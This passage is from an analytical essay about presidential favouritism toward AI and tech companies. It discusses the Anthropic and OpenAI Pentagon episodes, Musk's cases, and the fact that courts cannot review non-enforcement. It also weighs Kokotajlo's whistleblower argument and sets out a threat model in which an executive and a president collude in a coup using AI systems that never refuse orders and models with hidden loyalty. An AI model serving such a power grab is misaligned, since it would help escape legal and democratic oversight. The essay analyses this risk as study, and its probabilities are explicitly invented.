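
Both dropped cases have innocent explanations. A judge in Texas had already blocked the hiring case in 2023 because he doubted that the Justice Department's in-house judges held their posts lawfully. The new administration also had a much harsher immigration policy and little interest in suing on behalf of refugees. The labour board gave up its case after another federal board concluded that SpaceX came under the separate labour law for airlines and railways.

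In January 2025, Trump dismissed the labour board's general counsel and one of its members, which left the board without enough members to decide cases for most of the year. This helped every employer with a case before the board, so it is poor evidence of a favour to Musk. To show favouritism, one would have to check whether agencies dropped a smaller share of the cases against similar companies without Musk's connections.

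The known record therefore does not show that Musk had general protection from federal law. It is consistent with favours in some cases, but also with looser enforcement of labour and discrimination law against everyone. The evidence of political motive is stronger in Anthropic's case because officials put their reasons in writing.

### A trade instead of capture

A president who can reward and punish companies can trade favours with one without either side controlling the other. The administration can offer contracts, approve a merger, drop a case or challenge a state law. In return, the company can offer money, praise, or models without restrictions.

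Such a trade doesn't need an explicit agreement, which might be a crime. A company can see what happened to Anthropic and decide not to ask for similar limits. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, although it may simply have wanted the business and been satisfied with the terms. Officials can also return a favour by doing nothing, such as by letting an investigation run out of staff.

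Courts are much better at stopping unfair punishment than unfair leniency. Anthropic knew the government had harmed it, and it could sue. When officials spare a company, usually nobody has the right to challenge them. In Heckler v. Chaney (1985), the US Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. In United States v. Texas (2023), it ruled that two states could not sue the federal government for arresting too few immigrants. So although a court could block Trump's order against Anthropic within a month, it would have had little power to make the Justice Department investigate a friend of the president.

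Political favour can end suddenly, so relying on it is risky. Musk left the government at the end of May 2025. Within a week he and Trump were insulting each other in public, and Trump suggested cancelling Musk's government contracts. They later reconciled. An insider with a secret plan would have to worry that an unrelated quarrel could bring investigators to the company.

A president would also have a strong reason to stop an executive who planned to seize power alone, because the president would be the first to lose power. The trade is most dangerous when both expect to gain. The executive could supply AI systems that do not refuse orders, and the president could provide legal authority and keep federal investigators away. With the president's backing, the executive would also have less need to hide the models' loyalty.

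### Kokotajlo's argument about whistleblowers

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI without signing its exit agreement, argued in April 2025 that whistleblowers protect the public only if the president is not party to the plan they expose. Whistleblowers rely on others to act on what they reveal, and in the United States the people with the power to search a data centre and arrest an executive mostly work for the president.

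If the president is involved in the plot, a report to a federal agency could help the plotters by warning them and identifying the employee who talked. Most of the protections in the proposed federal whistleblower law would then help little, and Congress could not count on the Justice Department to prosecute witnesses who defied it. A president who has no part in a plot may still prefer not to look closely at a valuable ally, as the administration's handling of Jensen Huang suggests.

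Kokotajlo's "only" is too strong. An employee could tell a reporter or a state attorney general. The news could also reach soldiers and officials in time for them to refuse to take part, unless the plotters' AI systems had already replaced them.

### Who can act without the president

States, foreign governments and juries kept acting against Musk's companies while he was in favour. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay $243 million over a fatal crash involving Autopilot, its driver assistance system. That December, California's motor vehicle department ruled that Tesla's marketing of the system had misled buyers, and threatened to suspend its licence to sell cars in the state. Tesla then stopped using the name Autopilot in its Californian marketing. The marketing resembled the conduct behind the largest item in the Senate staff's estimate, and California could act on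 it without federal help.

The European Commission fined X, Musk's social network, €120 million in December 2025 for breaking EU rules on online platforms. Britain's communications regulator and California's attorney general opened investigations within days of each other in January 2026, after people had used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexual images of real people. French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices in February.

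Washington can still put pressure on these authorities. Less than three weeks after the European fine, the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the rules, from entering the country. Californian officials face a president who has ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Neither measure stopped the investigations of Grok.

The worked example gives some idea of what independent authorities are worth. Suppose the federal government responds to half of all exposures. Suppose also that a state, a foreign government, a court acting on a private lawsuit and a rival company each respond to one in ten, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the five responds is

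r = 1 − 0.5 × 0.9^4 ≈ 0.67

If the president blocks every federal response, r falls to 1 − 0.9^4, or about 0.34. At the original exposure rate of 0.7 a year, the insiders' chance of success rises from 0.19 to 0.24, compared with 0.30 if nobody could act. So with these invented numbers, the four weaker authorities preserve slightly more than half of the effect of scrutiny.

One in ten may be too high, since a response has to stop the misconduct, and a €120 million fine would not stop a coup. Every action against Musk's companies described here also concerned a product that the public could use or see. European regulators cannot search an American data centre, and customers cannot complain about a model they have no access to. A state attorney general could do more, using subpoenas and state police, but would first need to learn of the plan.

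A friendly administration's protection can also end when it leaves office. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges for a federal crime, longer than a president's four-year term, so a new administration could bring some cases that its predecessor ignored. That gives insiders who rely on the president's protection a reason to help keep the president's party in office. A departing president can pardon them for federal crimes, but not for state ones.
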